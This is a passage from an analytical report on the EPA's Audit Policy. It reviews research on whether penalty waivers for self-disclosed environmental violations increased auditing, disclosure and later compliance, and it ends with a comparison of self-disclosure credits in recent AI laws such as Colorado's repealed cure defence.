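Chemical reporting violations still made up more than half of the total, but their share had fallen. The share of Clean Air Act violations, which had hardly appeared among the earlier disclosures, rose the most. Some of these may have involved excess emissions, but a firm can also violate the Act by lacking a permit or filing a report late. Water and Superfund violations remained a very small share.

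The portal figures may understate the more serious disclosures, because firms that want the New Owner terms deal with EPA staff instead of using the portal. These are the firms that EPA most hoped would disclose major pollution. Even so, most disclosures by other firms are of minor violations, as the sceptics found.

Weaker enforcement could strengthen this pattern. In fiscal 2025, EPA made just over 14,000 compliance checks, including nearly 8,300 inspections. If it still regulates about 1.1 million facilities, as it did in 2005, it checked at most about 1.3 percent of them. By Pfaff and Sanchirico's formula, a firm that faced only this risk of being checked would disclose only if the gravity-based penalty made up almost 99 percent of its fine, slightly more than in GTE's case. Most firms face a higher risk because of state inspections and outside complaints.

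## Whether the policy increased self-policing, and what moved firms to disclose

Thousands of firms have disclosed violations under the Audit Policy, but there is no good evidence that they audit more than they would have without it. Researchers have learned more about what leads a firm to disclose. Most of their findings suggest that attention from regulators, such as a recent inspection, makes disclosure more likely, although one large study found no such effect.

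### How many firms have disclosed

In May 1999, EPA announced that 455 organisations had disclosed violations at about 1,850 facilities (EPA 1999). By October the totals were about 670 organisations and 2,700 facilities. A summary of the policy by Japan's Ministry of the Environment gives about 4,000 businesses and more than 11,300 facilities by fiscal 2006. EPA counted nearly 28,000 facilities from 1995 to 2020. These totals work out to roughly 700 facilities a year at first and about 1,200 a year from late 1999 to 2020.

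EPA has treated the growth as a success. Stafford notes that EPA's enforcement report for 2002 listed a 26 percent rise in the number of disclosing companies among the year's highlights. But very few of the firms that could disclose do. About 1,500 facilities disclosed in 2005, or one in 730 of the 1.1 million that EPA regulated. Refusals to reduce penalties do not explain the low number. Stafford found penalty records for 70 percent of the disclosures from 2001 to 2005, and EPA waived the whole penalty in 97 percent of those cases.

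EPA counted 957 facilities in fiscal 2025, which is below the earlier yearly average. One year's figure means little, though, because a single company can disclose violations at hundreds of sites. EPA's review of the policy (1999) reported that at least 900 of the first 1,850 facilities belonged to organisations that disclosed violations at more than one facility.

### Why the counts do not measure auditing

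EPA's counts leave out firms that audit and find nothing wrong, and firms that correct a violation without telling anyone. There are probably many such firms. In the late 1990s the National Conference of State Legislatures surveyed 988 manufacturing facilities in more than 30 states. Fewer than 30 percent of those that audited had ever told a regulator about a violation they found in an audit. EPA's counts also include firms that were already auditing before 1995 and firms that found their violations by chance.

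EPA also offered the policy to the whole country at once, so researchers cannot compare firms that had the offer with similar firms that did not. If auditing grew after 1995, it might have grown without the policy.

The legislatures' survey comes closest to a before-and-after measurement, because it asked environmental managers whether their facility audited at the time and whether it had done so four years earlier, before EPA issued its policy. Two EPA officials, Stoner and Miller (1999), in *National Conference of State Legislatures Study Finds That State Environmental Audit Laws*, give the results by type of state:

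| State has | Facilities auditing four years earlier | Facilities auditing when surveyed | Auditing facilities that had disclosed a violation from an audit |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Privilege or immunity law | 74% | 78% | 28% |
| Audit policy only | 76% | 82% | 29% |
| Neither | 73% | 80% | 29% |

Auditing rose by four to seven percentage points in all three groups. EPA's policy applied in every state, so the survey cannot separate its effect from other national trends. Even if the policy caused the whole increase, it changed the behaviour of only a few facilities in every hundred, because about three-quarters were already auditing. The surveyed facilities were fairly large plants with major permits, so smaller firms may have responded differently. The survey also did not show whether audits became more thorough.

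Stoner and Miller conclude that the state laws did nothing to encourage auditing or disclosure. The survey supports this conclusion less strongly than they suggest. If the three groups were about equal in size, a gap in auditing rates of less than about six percentage points could easily be due to chance. The survey also put privilege and immunity laws in the same group, which could hide an effect of immunity alone. EPA, which opposed these laws, paid for the study but did not write the questions or conduct the interviews.

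### What firms said about their reasons

Firms say they audit largely because of inspectors. The 1995 Price Waterhouse survey covered 369 companies, most of them with at least 100 employees and $10 million in sales. Of those that audited, 96 percent said one reason was to find and correct problems before an inspection revealed them. Many also said they would audit more if regulators reduced penalties. EPA used this answer to support its policy, but it doesn't show whether firms did audit more once EPA offered the reductions.

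EPA surveyed users of the policy in 1998 and published the findings the next year. EPA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (1998), which announced the survey, called it a customer satisfaction survey. EPA received only about 50 replies, all from firms that had already disclosed violations. Of these respondents, 44 (88 percent) said they would use the policy again.

EPA's *Audit User's Survey Results Part I* (1998) includes a less publicised question about whether respondents would have disclosed without the policy. Twenty-four said yes, five said no, and most of the others were unsure. Going by these answers, the policy was decisive for at least a tenth of respondents and at most about half.

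Both limits are uncertain. Companies have good reason not to tell their regulator that they would have hidden a violation, so some of the 24 may have overstated their willingness to disclose. Several cited a company rule or a legal duty to report. Two would have used EPA's older terms for disclosing violations of the toxic substances law, so the alternative to the Audit Policy was not always full punishment.

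In the same survey, one company was developing an audit system for the whole corporation, and another called the policy a reason to audit more often. But 35 of the respondents had a formal audit programme, and 13 said the policy had not led them to improve their management systems. Some firms probably began auditing or audited more, but the survey cannot show how common this was among firms that never disclosed.

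### Offers followed by inspections

In what it calls a Compliance Incentive Program, EPA also writes to companies in a particular industry about violations common there, invites them to disclose in exchange for reduced penalties, and warns that it will then inspect or prosecute those that do not disclose.

In 1996, EPA's Midwest office wrote to 22 steel mini-mills, which make steel in electric furnaces. The office enclosed guidance on auditing, held a workshop, and said that inspections would begin in 1997. Twelve of the 22 companies disclosed violations, and none had to pay a penalty.

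EPA used a similar approach with rock-crushing companies in Missouri, most of which had not done required tests of their dust emissions. For three months, the companies could report their violations and pay a fixed penalty well below the usual amount. Forty-five companies reported violations at 70 plants and paid about $20,000 on average. EPA then pursued companies that had not reported, and settled the last of these cases for about $400,000.

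More than half of the mills responded, which is far above the usual disclosure rate. But EPA had chosen industries where it expected to find violations, and it gave the companies advice, a discount and a threat together. Without similar companies that received only one of these, it is impossible to say which mattered most. The Missouri programme also shows that firms will come forward for less than a full waiver if they believe EPA will otherwise pursue them.

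### Evidence that enforcement leads to disclosure

Short and Toffel (2008), in *Coerced Confessions*, studied what made facilities across many industries more likely to disclose violations under the Audit Policy, including the role of enforcement. They built a data set of disclosures that followed facilities over time, so they could relate a disclosure to what regulators had recently done at that facility.

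Facilities were more likely to disclose if they had recently faced one of several enforcement measures. *Turning Themselves In* (Short and Toffel, 2005), an earlier draft, lists these as an inspection, an enforcement action, or an EPA initiative aimed narrowly at facilities of that kind. Larger facilities also disclosed more. Short and Toffel concluded that cooperative programmes can add to coercive enforcement but cannot replace it.

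A firm gets no credit for a violation that an inspector has already found, so inspections can lead to disclosures only by making firms worry about their other violations or by showing them what else to check. Either effect would help EPA, but only the first depends on fear of punishment.

Inspections and disclosures could also be linked because inspectors visit the facilities they suspect. Those facilities probably have more violations to disclose, even if the inspection has no effect. Following facilities over time helps to show whether the inspection or the disclosure came first, but does not rule out this explanation. For example, an expanding plant might attract an inspector and break a permit rule in the same year.

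Short and Toffel also examined the state laws that industry had fought for. Immunity was associated with more disclosure, although they call this only "some evidence" in their draft, and privilege was not. State immunity does not bind EPA, but a firm that discloses to EPA also exposes itself to the state, and the association likely arises because immunity reduces that risk. In 1999, EPA proposed telling firms that it would inform the state agency when a disclosure concerned a programme the state ran.

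Audit privilege is much less useful to a firm that has decided to disclose a violation, because EPA will learn of the violation anyway. This weakens the claim that privilege leads firms to disclose violations, but it does not settle whether privilege leads them to conduct more audits.

### Evidence that enforcement makes no difference

*Corporate self-policing and the environment* (Stretesky, 2006) reached the opposite conclusion about enforcement. It compared all 551 companies that disclosed a violation under the policy in fiscal 1999 and 2000 with 551 chosen at random from those EPA had caught breaking the law in the same period.

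The table gives the main results from the project's final report, *Identifying Methods for Improving The Effectiveness of Audit Policies and Laws* (Stretesky). The odds ratios in the last column show how each characteristic changes the odds that a company disclosed rather than was caught, after adjusting for the other characteristics. A ratio of 1 means no association, and a range that includes 1 means the data are compatible with no association.

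| Characteristic | Caught by EPA | Disclosed | Adjusted odds ratio (95% range) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Inspections per facility, previous two years | 0.37 | 0.89 | 1.04 (0.94–1.16) |
| Enforcement actions, previous two years | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.82 (0.64–1.04) |
| In an industry that EPA targeted with letters | 7% | 31% | 3.37 (2.02–5.62) |
| Company size (index) | −0.53 | 0.56 | 2.58 (1.97–3.38) |
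| Violation of EPCRA | 8% | 58% | 13.64 (8.71–21.35) |

Inspections and enforcement actions had no clear association with disclosure once Stretesky adjusted for differences between companies, such as size and type of violation. The unadjusted figures seem to support Short and Toffel, because disclosing companies had more than twice as many inspections per facility as the companies the EPA caught, and more than twice as many enforcement actions. But the disclosing companies were also much larger, and most were disclosing chemical reporting violations.

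Stretesky suggested that large companies disclose more because they can afford staff who monitor compliance and keep up with changes in the law. The very high ratio for EPCRA fits Pfaff and Sanchirico's finding that firms mostly disclose missing paperwork.

The result for EPA's letters is less clear. Companies in targeted industries had over three times the odds of disclosing, but the odds ratio fell to 1.78, with a range of 0.77 to 4.13, when Stretesky compared companies only with others in the same industry. That range includes both no effect and a fourfold increase in the odds. Stretesky also recorded whether EPA targeted a company's industry, not whether the company received a letter, so the measure varied little among companies in the same industry.

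Stretesky concluded that mailings, inspections and enforcement did little to improve self-policing and that EPA might spend the money better elsewhere. The evidence doesn't fully support this conclusion for mailings, because Stretesky's own analysis suggested that letters made a difference to smaller companies, which may not have known about the policy before.

### Why the studies disagree

The choice of comparison group could produce much of the conflict. Suppose there are 1,000 violators that regulators rarely inspect and 1,000 that they inspect often, and that more inspections double both the number of firms that disclose and the number that EPA catches:

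| | Rarely inspected | Often inspected |
|---|---:|---:|
| Disclose | 10 | 20 |
| Stay silent and are caught | 20 | 40 |
| Stay silent and are not caught | 970 | 940 |

The share of firms that disclose rises from 1 percent in the first group to 2 percent in the second, so a study that includes the silent firms will find that inspections double disclosure. Stretesky's method leaves out the silent firms (the bottom row) and compares disclosers only with caught violators. The first group has 10 disclosers and 20 caught violators, and the second has 20 and 40. The ratio is one to two in both groups, so inspections appear to have no effect.

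Stretesky measured whether EPA was more likely to learn of a violation from the company or from its own work. If inspections increase disclosures but increase detections by at least as much, this method cannot show the increase in disclosures. Its advantage is that every company in the comparison had broken the law. In Short and Toffel's data, facilities that disclosed nothing may have had nothing to disclose, and if inspectors tend to avoid such facilities, the link between inspections and disclosure will look stronger than it is.

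The studies also used different units of analysis. Stretesky studied companies, reasoning that a company's managers decide whether to disclose, and averaged inspections across all its facilities. If inspectors visit one of a company's 100 plants, the average rises by only 0.01, however much the visit alarms that plant's manager. Short and Toffel studied individual facilities, so they could relate the visit to what the same plant did next. But counting facilities can make one decision at headquarters look like hundreds of separate disclosures, as it did at GTE.

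A smaller study of air pollution supports part of each position. Stretesky and Gabriel published it in 2005, after Stretesky presented an early version at a workshop (proceedings in EPA's *Corporate Environmental Behavior and the Effectiveness of Government Interventions*, 2004). The study compared all 59 companies that had disclosed a qualifying violation of the Clean Air Act with 59 that EPA had caught violating the same law. Limiting the study to one law kept the many EPCRA paperwork cases from distorting the comparison.

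Inspections and penalties at a company's own facilities did not affect whether it disclosed violations, and neither did EPA's special offers to industries. But companies were more likely to disclose if regulators often inspected their industry in their region. This suggests that managers pay attention to what happens to similar firms nearby, even if inspectors have not visited their own facilities.

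That result did not appear in the larger study, where the adjusted ratio for inspections in the same industry and region was 0.82, with a range of 0.62 to 1.07. This is possibly because 58 percent of the disclosers in the larger study had broken EPCRA, and companies may not expect a routine inspection to find a missing chemical report. The earlier result may also have been due to chance, since that study covered only 118 companies.

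On balance, the evidence suggests that enforcement leads some firms to disclose. Short and Toffel's comparison is better suited to that question than Stretesky's, and Stafford's 2007 study also found that frequently inspected facilities disclose more. Stretesky's null result would be expected if inspections increased disclosures and detections together. The size of the effect is much less certain, because no one has varied inspections at random to see how firms respond.

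### The "compliance first" memorandum

EPA is now changing both its offer to firms and the threat of enforcement behind it. In a memorandum dated December 5, 2025, *Reinforcing a “Compliance First” Orientation for Compliance Assurance and Civil Enforcement Activities*, Pritzlaff (2025) told staff to begin every case by asking how the firm could comply most quickly and efficiently. The instructions took effect at once for civil cases, including those already under way, but did not change EPA's approach to Superfund sites.

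Some of the memorandum's instructions should encourage disclosure. Staff are to promote voluntary audits and self-reporting ("find and fix") and to keep firms informed throughout an inspection so there are "no surprises". Pritzlaff also wanted EPA to act quickly to limit what he considered abusive citizen suits. Geis and Patel explain that many environmental laws bar citizen suits if the government is already diligently pursuing the violation. A firm that fears lawsuits from its neighbours more than a fine might therefore be more willing to disclose, although courts disagree about what counts as diligent.

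Other instructions give firms that don't disclose violations less reason to fear enforcement. Staff should use formal enforcement when help and informal action cannot bring quick compliance, and must refer any ambiguity in the law to more senior officials. They also need approval from the head of the enforcement office before negotiating for third-party audits. Pritzlaff still allowed immediate formal action in emergencies, for blatant or knowing and repeated violations, and against firms that refuse to provide information.

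The memorandum therefore makes firms more comfortable disclosing violations but also gives them less need to do so. In the decision tree described earlier, as a firm's chance of being fined falls, it will stop paying for audits before it stops disclosing the violations it already knows about.

### Enforcement figures for 2025

EPA's official results show no decline in enforcement. The agency completed 2,127 civil cases in fiscal 2025, the most in nine years, and conducted nearly 8,300 inspections, the second-most in eight years. But the fiscal year began in October 2024, almost four months before the change of administration, and cases usually take longer than that to complete. *Trump EPA touts enforcement. Ex-staffers credit Biden* (Bogardus, 2026) reports that former officials credited the previous administration with the results.

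Sellers, Nost and colleagues (2026), in *EPA’s Enforcement Report Press Release*, looked at EPA's data for the new administration's first year instead. They write for EDGI, a group that tracks federal environmental data and is strongly critical of the administration. Of 947 well-documented air pollution cases that EPA concluded in that year, 87 percent relied on inspections from before it began. New inspections fell under each of four major laws:

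| Inspections, January 21 to December 31 | 2021 | 2024 | 2025 | Change, 2024–2025 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Toxic Substances Control Act | 1,430 | 1,284 | 834 | −35% |
| Hazardous waste law | 2,055 | 1,627 | 1,410 | −13% |
| Clean Air Act | 1,755 | 1,897 | 1,662 | −12% |
| Clean Water Act | 2,089 | 3,194 | 3,111 | −3% |

Federal penalties in administrative cases also fell in the administration's first year, from $68 million to $54 million, even though EPA concluded more of these cases than in the year before (3,288, up from 2,944). The share of cases with no penalty rose from 62 percent to 69 percent, continuing a trend that began before 2025. That share had already doubled under the previous administration, from 29 percent in that administration's first year. The increase was much sharper among cases that EPA both opened and settled within the year, where the share with no penalty rose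 from 18 percent to 71 percent.

The EPA's civil penalties for fiscal 2025 totaled more than $652 million, but about $600 million of that came from three settlements over illegally imported vehicles. A typical chemical plant would learn little from those settlements about its own chance of a fine.

### What the studies predict, and what the figures can show

If Short and Toffel are right, disclosures should fall along with inspections and penalties, unless EPA compensates by targeting particular industries. The fall should be largest for the toxic substances law, where inspections dropped most, and slight for the Clean Water Act. Violations of the toxic substances law made up almost 13 percent of those that firms disclosed through the portal from 2016 to 2020, so a large drop should be visible.

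Stretesky's larger study predicts little change. Disclosures would still come mainly from large companies reporting missing paperwork, and any increase would most likely come from smaller companies that learned of the policy through EPA's outreach. The air pollution study predicts fewer Clean Air Act disclosures in industries and regions where inspectors visit less often.

It is too early to tell from the disclosure figures which of these predictions is right. The 538 disclosures and new-owner agreements in fiscal 2025 are roughly in line with the portal's yearly totals from 2016 to 2020, although those totals leave out many new owners. More importantly, fiscal 2025 ended on September 30, two months before Pritzlaff's memorandum. Stretesky counted inspections over the two years before each disclosure, and if firms respond that slowly, the drop in inspections during 2025 could still be affecting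 them in 2027.

Even a later national total could mislead, because it might hardly change if some firms stop disclosing and others disclose more. Some may stop because they no longer expect a fine, while others may hurry to settle old violations before a stricter administration takes office. Researchers would learn more by comparing disclosures with changes in inspections for each law, industry and region, and by counting disclosures by new owners separately.

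## Whether firms that disclose go on to comply better

Waiving a penalty is easier to justify if the firm complies better afterwards. EPA hopes that the auditing behind many disclosures will also prevent problems beyond those disclosed. The most careful evidence that auditing has this effect is about accidental releases of toxic chemicals.

### Accidental releases after disclosure

Audits can prevent accidents by catching simple problems. For example, storage tanks must stand inside a berm, a low wall that can hold the contents if the tank ruptures. Someone who checks the berms regularly will notice if one has crumbled.

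Toffel and Short (2008), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, tested whether facilities had fewer accidents after disclosing violations. They followed facilities regulated under the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003 and counted "one-time releases", toxic emissions outside normal production, such as a spill from a ruptured tank. Facilities report these each year to the Toxics Release Inventory, a public EPA database.

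An earlier draft, Toffel and Short (2007), *Coming Clean...and Cleaning Up?*, had used violations instead of releases and found that disclosers' compliance records improved. But the number of violations, unlike the number of releases, depends on how lenient the inspectors are. An inspector who appreciates a firm's candour may cite it for fewer violations on the next visit, and a firm inspected less often will also get fewer citations.

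Toffel and Short had already shown that regulators have often recently inspected or penalised the facilities that disclose, which makes it hard to compare them fairly with others. For each discloser, they therefore looked for facilities in the same industry that had not disclosed, and that had exactly the same number of inspections, violations and enforcement actions in each of the two years before the disclosure. For example, if a paint factory disclosed a violation in 1999, after one inspection in 1997 and two inspections and a citation in 1998, its matches would be all the non-disclosing paint factories with that same record.

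The sample included 19,986 facilities, 688 of which had disclosed violations. The analysis of releases covered 5,582 that reported to the Toxics Release Inventory. Toffel and Short measured how each facility changed from two years before the disclosure to five years after, then compared the facilities that disclosed with their matches. They adjusted for changes in employment and production.

Releases fell by 20 percent after disclosure, relative to the matched facilities. The average facility had been having 1.7 releases a year, so this is a drop of about 0.35 a year. The improvement was concentrated at facilities with clean records, meaning no violations or enforcement actions in the year of disclosure or the two years before. The table gives the results for releases and inspections, with 95 percent ranges calculated from the reported standard errors.

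| Change after disclosure, relative to matched facilities | All disclosers | Clean record | Poor record |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Accidental releases | −20% (−27 to −12) | −23% (−33 to −12) | −7% (−20 to +8) |
| Inspections | −17% (−24 to −9) | −23% (−31 to −12) | −4% (−17 to +10) |

Facilities with poor records may have improved somewhat too. The data are consistent with anything from a 20 percent fall in their releases to an 8 percent rise. The difference between the two groups is just short of statistical significance by the usual standard (p = 0.06).

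The journal version, by Toffel and Short (2011), also concluded that disclosers' environmental performance improved, and it reported better regulatory compliance as well.

### What the matching cannot rule out

Matching removes differences that appear in EPA's records, and comparing each facility with itself removes anything that stays constant, such as its location. Neither method removes the effect of a change that happened only at the discloser around the time it disclosed. Suppose a company appoints a new environmental manager, who replaces some old valves and also clears up a backlog of missing reports. The company discloses the missing reports and has fewer spills, but because of the new valves rather than the disclosure. The same could happen when a plant changes hands, and EPA thinks new owners are especially willing to disclose.

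Toffel and Short checked whether releases at the two groups had been changing differently in the two years before disclosure, and found no clear difference. This makes it less likely that disclosers were already improving, or that they disclosed after an unusually bad year and then returned to normal. The check can't rule out that a new manager who arrived in the year of the disclosure was responsible for both the disclosure and any later improvement.

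Facilities also report their own releases, so the count depends on how completely they report. Correcting a disclosed violation probably makes a facility look worse on this measure, because most disclosures concern chemical reporting, and a firm that has just corrected its reporting should count its releases more completely. A facility could also seem cleaner by reporting less, but this is less likely. A bigger limitation is that the count treats a minor leak and a ruptured tank equally, so it does not show how much less toxic material escaped. It also includes releases caused by floods and earthquakes, which audits could not prevent.

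The 688 matched disclosers were a minority of the nearly 3,500 facilities that disclosed from 1997 to 2003. Toffel and Short had to drop any discloser without a match. Facilities with unusual records were probably the hardest to match, so the results may not apply to them.

### Which disclosers get fewer inspections

EPA does not promise fewer inspections to firms that disclose, and the EPA staff Toffel and Short talked to disagreed about whether disclosure makes a firm look more or less suspect. A former EPA attorney said the agency tended to treat a disclosure as a "red flag". One inspector said she would be less suspicious of a firm that disclosed. Another said disclosure would raise suspicion, since a facility that makes one mistake is probably making others.

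Inspections fell by 17 percent after disclosure. The average facility in the sample had 0.64 inspections a year, so this meant about one fewer inspection every nine years. Inspections clearly fell only for facilities with clean records, which were the ones whose releases had clearly fallen. Toffel and Short conclude that regulators were good at telling which disclosers deserved less scrutiny.

Stafford's 2007 study of hazardous waste facilities found a much larger reduction in the chance of an inspection, and the reduction was greatest for facilities with poor records. The study covered about 631,000 facilities and examined which ones regulators inspected in 2002. Of these, 325 had disclosed a violation of any environmental law in 2001. The table gives the estimated chance of an inspection for a typical facility of each kind.

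| Typical facility | Without a disclosure | After a disclosure |
|---|---:|---:|
| All facilities | 1.87% | 0.04% |
| No violation detected, 1997–2001 | 1.57% | 0.12% |
| At least one violation detected, 1997–2001 | 15.33% | 0.08% |

A facility with a poor record was almost ten times as likely to be inspected as one with a good record, and disclosing eliminated the difference. A disclosure lowered the typical facility's chance of inspection by 1.83 percentage points, which is large compared with the 2.39-point increase that followed a first detected violation.

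### Why the two studies disagree

Chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference. Toffel and Short's range for facilities with poor records rules out a fall of much more than 17 percent, while Stafford estimates a fall of over 99 percent.

How often regulators visit may be part of the explanation. Only 3 percent of the hazardous waste facilities were inspected in 2001, and nearly 90 percent had gone five years without an inspection. When inspectors visit so few sites, they can easily skip one for a year. They visited the air facilities far more often, perhaps partly on a routine schedule that a disclosure would not change.

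Stafford also looked only at the year after disclosure, while Toffel and Short looked at up to five years. If inspectors stay away briefly and then return, Stafford would find a large effect and Toffel and Short a small one. This would help explain why the effects differ in size, but not why facilities with poor records gained the most in one study and nothing measurable in the other. The studies also define a poor record differently. Stafford counted any violation detected over five years, so some of those facilities may have had two or three clean years before they disclosed.

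The difference in methods may matter most. Toffel and Short compared each facility with its own past. Stafford compared different facilities in a single year and had to account for facilities being more likely to disclose when they expect an inspection. Stafford did this using state immunity laws, assuming that they encourage firms to disclose but do not affect which facilities inspectors visit. The assumption about inspectors is doubtful. In Stafford's own 2005 study of larger hazardous waste facilities, immunity was associated with more inspections, although it had no clear effect on them in the 2007 data. Because the 2007 data include only 325 disclosers and few inspections, they are better evidence that inspections fell than that they fell almost to zero.

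The disagreement matters because some firms may disclose to keep inspectors away. If the facilities rewarded with fewer inspections have clean records, the public loses little, since those facilities have fewer accidents after they disclose. If they have poor records, a firm with a serious problem has the most to gain from disclosing a trivial one. Stafford warns that such a firm could use this "enforcement holiday" to commit worse violations. Toffel and Short found no clear improvement among disclosers with poor records, so inspectors would be neglecting the facilities that most need inspection.

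So far this can only have happened on a small scale. About 5 in 10,000 hazardous waste facilities disclosed a violation in 2001, and regulators were already ignoring most of the other facilities. The risk would grow if EPA attracted many more disclosures.

### When firms keep their promises

In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), Short and Toffel examined when a firm's commitment to police itself leads to better compliance, again using data on facilities under the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003. According to the magazine Stanford Social Innovation Review, facilities that had made this commitment complied better if regulators kept watching them. Those that made it only after EPA threatened to punish them did not improve.

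Short argues that a threat turns self-policing from a matter of honesty into a game of cat and mouse. James Salzman, a law professor who had been an environmental manager at S.C. Johnson, told the magazine that audits need the support of senior managers, which is more likely "if it comes organically than if it comes at gunpoint". A simpler explanation is that firms that come forward only under threat may have already been the most reluctant to comply. If so, the threat did no harm, but it brought in firms that were unlikely to change.

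Under either explanation, EPA should be cautious about judging its offers to particular industries by how many firms respond. The high response rate among steel mini-mills, for example, does not show that they complied better in later years. Short also said that audits do not help when regulators impose them in settlements, a practice now common in many fields.

The finding about surveillance also complicates the case for inspecting disclosers less. If firms keep their promises because regulators are watching, rewarding them with fewer inspections removes part of their reason to do so. A 17 percent cut in inspections probably leaves enough surveillance in place, but the near-total cut that Stafford estimated would not.

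### Compliance among all hazardous waste facilities

Comparing disclosers with other facilities leaves out firms that audit and correct their violations without telling EPA. Stafford's 2005 study includes them by measuring whether compliance improved among regulated facilities in general. It followed about 9,500 large generators and handlers of hazardous waste from 1992 to 2001, before and after the policy took effect.

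Regulators usually learn of a violation only if they inspect, so a fall in detected violations could mean that inspectors made fewer visits. Stafford therefore estimated the chance of an inspection and the chance of a violation together. The table shows the results for a typical facility in New York, adding one policy at a time. The last row adds a state policy that reduces penalties for disclosed violations without generally requiring an audit.

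| Policies in force | Chance of inspection | Chance of violation |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 30% | 21% |
| Federal Audit Policy | 31% | 18% |
| Federal policy and state privilege | 28% | 15% |
| Federal policy, state privilege and immunity | 32% | 16% |
| All of these and a state self-disclosure policy | 22% | 12% |

The federal policy had no statistically significant overall effect on violations, despite the three-point fall after it began. Violations fell significantly in one of EPA's ten regions, the Pacific Southwest, and rose significantly in another, around the northern Rocky Mountains. Facilities with operating permits violated less often after the policy began, and facilities that took in other firms' waste violated more often. As with the state legislatures' survey, national trends could also explain any change.

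Finding no effect on the overall violation rate would not contradict Toffel and Short, because so few facilities disclose. In 2001, about 4 in 1,000 large generators did. If 21 percent of those would otherwise have been violating the law, and disclosure stopped every one of them, the overall rate would have fallen by less than a tenth of a percentage point. If the policy did cause a fall of three points, almost all of it would have to come from firms that audited but disclosed nothing.

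The results for the states are clearer and give some support to the case for audit privilege. Privilege alone was associated with fewer violations, even though inspectors visited less often. Stafford suggests that it may encourage firms to audit and fix problems before they become violations. This is evidence against Dana's prediction that privilege would make firms less careful. But states chose when to pass these laws, and they may have been changing their approach to enforcement in other ways too. Almost no state had immunity without privilege, so the effect of immunity alone is also hard to determine.

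### Whether auditing improves compliance

The case for the policy depends on audits improving compliance, which is hard to test because firms rarely have to tell anyone that they audit. In Michigan, however, a firm must notify the state before an audit if it wants immunity for the violations it finds. Evans, Liu and Stafford (2012), in *Firm Decision-making Structure and Compliance with Environmental Regulations*, used these notices to study 2,811 facilities regulated under the Clean Air Act. Only 111 (4 percent) had given notice of an audit between 1998 and 2003.

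Evans and colleagues were trying to explain why two studies from 2011 had reached different results. Khanna and Widyawati had studied facilities owned by large American companies in the S&P 500 that had answered a survey about their environmental management. Facilities complied better with the Clean Air Act at the time if their parent company said it had an audit programme. The other study, by Evans, Liu and Stafford themselves, used the Michigan notices to identify audits at manufacturers that generated hazardous waste, and found that audits had no significant effect on whether those facilities complied with the hazardous waste law in the long term.

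The studies covered different laws and periods, but Evans and colleagues suspected that it also mattered whether auditing was measured by company or by facility. If a company audits three of its ten plants, a survey of companies may count all ten as audited. Counting this way would have misclassified about 10 percent of 730 Michigan facilities whose owners had more than one site.

In their 2012 study, Evans and colleagues counted a facility as compliant if it reported no violations in any quarter from April 2004 to March 2007, and 80 percent of facilities met this standard. Their model allowed for the possibility that facilities worried about violations are more likely to audit. At first, auditing was associated with better compliance (an estimate of 1.41 on the model's scale, with a standard error of 0.25). When they also accounted for whether the owner was publicly traded and whether it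 had several sites in the state, the estimate fell to −0.51 (standard error 0.87) and the apparent benefit disappeared.

This suggests that some of the better compliance attributed to audits is due to the kind of company that conducts them, but it does not show that audits are useless. With only 111 audited facilities, the second estimate is too imprecise to rule out either a large benefit or a large harm. Some of the other facilities probably audited without giving notice, which would make any benefit look smaller. The study also measured compliance up to nine years after an audit, when the effect of a single audit could easily have worn off. Khanna and Widyawati, who found a benefit, measured compliance while the audit programmes were running.

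### The policy and the firms that use it

Toffel and Short's results are good evidence that facilities with clean records have fewer accidents after they disclose. They are weaker evidence that self-policing caused the drop, since a new manager could have led to both the disclosure and the drop in accidents. They provide little evidence about whether EPA's penalty discount reduced accidents, because some of these firms would have audited and disclosed without it.

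As a rough calculation, 100 disclosing facilities would have 35 fewer releases a year in total at the study's average rate. In EPA's 1998 survey, the policy was decisive for between a tenth and half of the firms that used it. If self-policing prevented all 35 releases and the surveyed firms were typical, the discount would account for about 4 to 18 of them.

EPA can use disclosures to decide where to send inspectors if it knows that disclosers tend to behave better afterwards, even if it does not know why. Toffel and Short argue that disclosure can be a reliable sign of better behavior because the firm has to pay for its auditing and draw the regulator's attention to a violation, which a firm with more to hide may not want to risk. But firms with poor records also disclosed, so inspectors still had to consider each firm's history.

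Toffel and Short suggest that regulators could screen firms before admitting them to voluntary programmes, as some already do by accepting only firms with good records. The EPA does this to a small extent by denying reduced penalties for repeat violations. Stricter screening would make disclosure a better sign of good conduct, but it would also exclude the firms that probably have the most to disclose.

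Disclosure may also become a less reliable sign of good conduct as it gets easier and its rewards become better known. Stafford points out that EPA could attract more firms by publicising the drop in inspections that follows disclosure, but that this would also attract firms hoping to distract the agency from something worse. The online portal has made disclosure easier since 2015, so a disclosure today may be a weaker sign than one made in the years Toffel and Short studied.

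## What AI laws now offer developers who find their own violations

AI laws in Texas and the European Union (EU) give companies some credit for finding their own violations. Colorado enacted a similar rule but repealed it before it took effect. California, New York and the EU require developers to report serious incidents, without promising a smaller penalty in return. Unlike the EPA's policy, none of these laws offers a fixed penalty reduction for disclosure.

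### Colorado's cure defence

Colorado's AI Act of 2024 was meant to prevent discrimination by "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used to decide who gets a job or a loan. It covered both developers, who build the systems, and deployers, who use them. The Colorado General Assembly (2024) gave both a cure defence, which protects a firm that finds a violation itself and corrects it. The firm had to discover the violation through one of these:

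- feedback that it encouraged deployers or users to provide
- adversarial testing or red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave
- an internal review.

The firm also had to follow a recognised framework for managing AI risk, such as the one from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) combined with an international standard. If the attorney general sued, a firm that showed it met these terms would avoid the state's penalty entirely, but the defence did not protect it against claims under other laws.

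Suppose a bank tested its lending software and found that it rejected qualified older applicants. Finding and correcting the problem would have given the bank a complete defence if the state later sued, whether or not it had told the attorney general. However, according to BABL AI's *Colorado Governor Signs Landmark AI Consumer Protection Bill into Law*, a separate rule required deployers such as the bank to report discrimination to the attorney general within 90 days.

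No firm ever used the defence. Colorado postponed the act from February to June 30, 2026. After a federal lawsuit challenged the act, the attorney general promised not to enforce it that summer, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*. On May 14, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) attributes the change to growing concern about overregulation. The Future of Privacy Forum's comparison of the two laws (FPF, 2026) confirms that the new one drops the defence.

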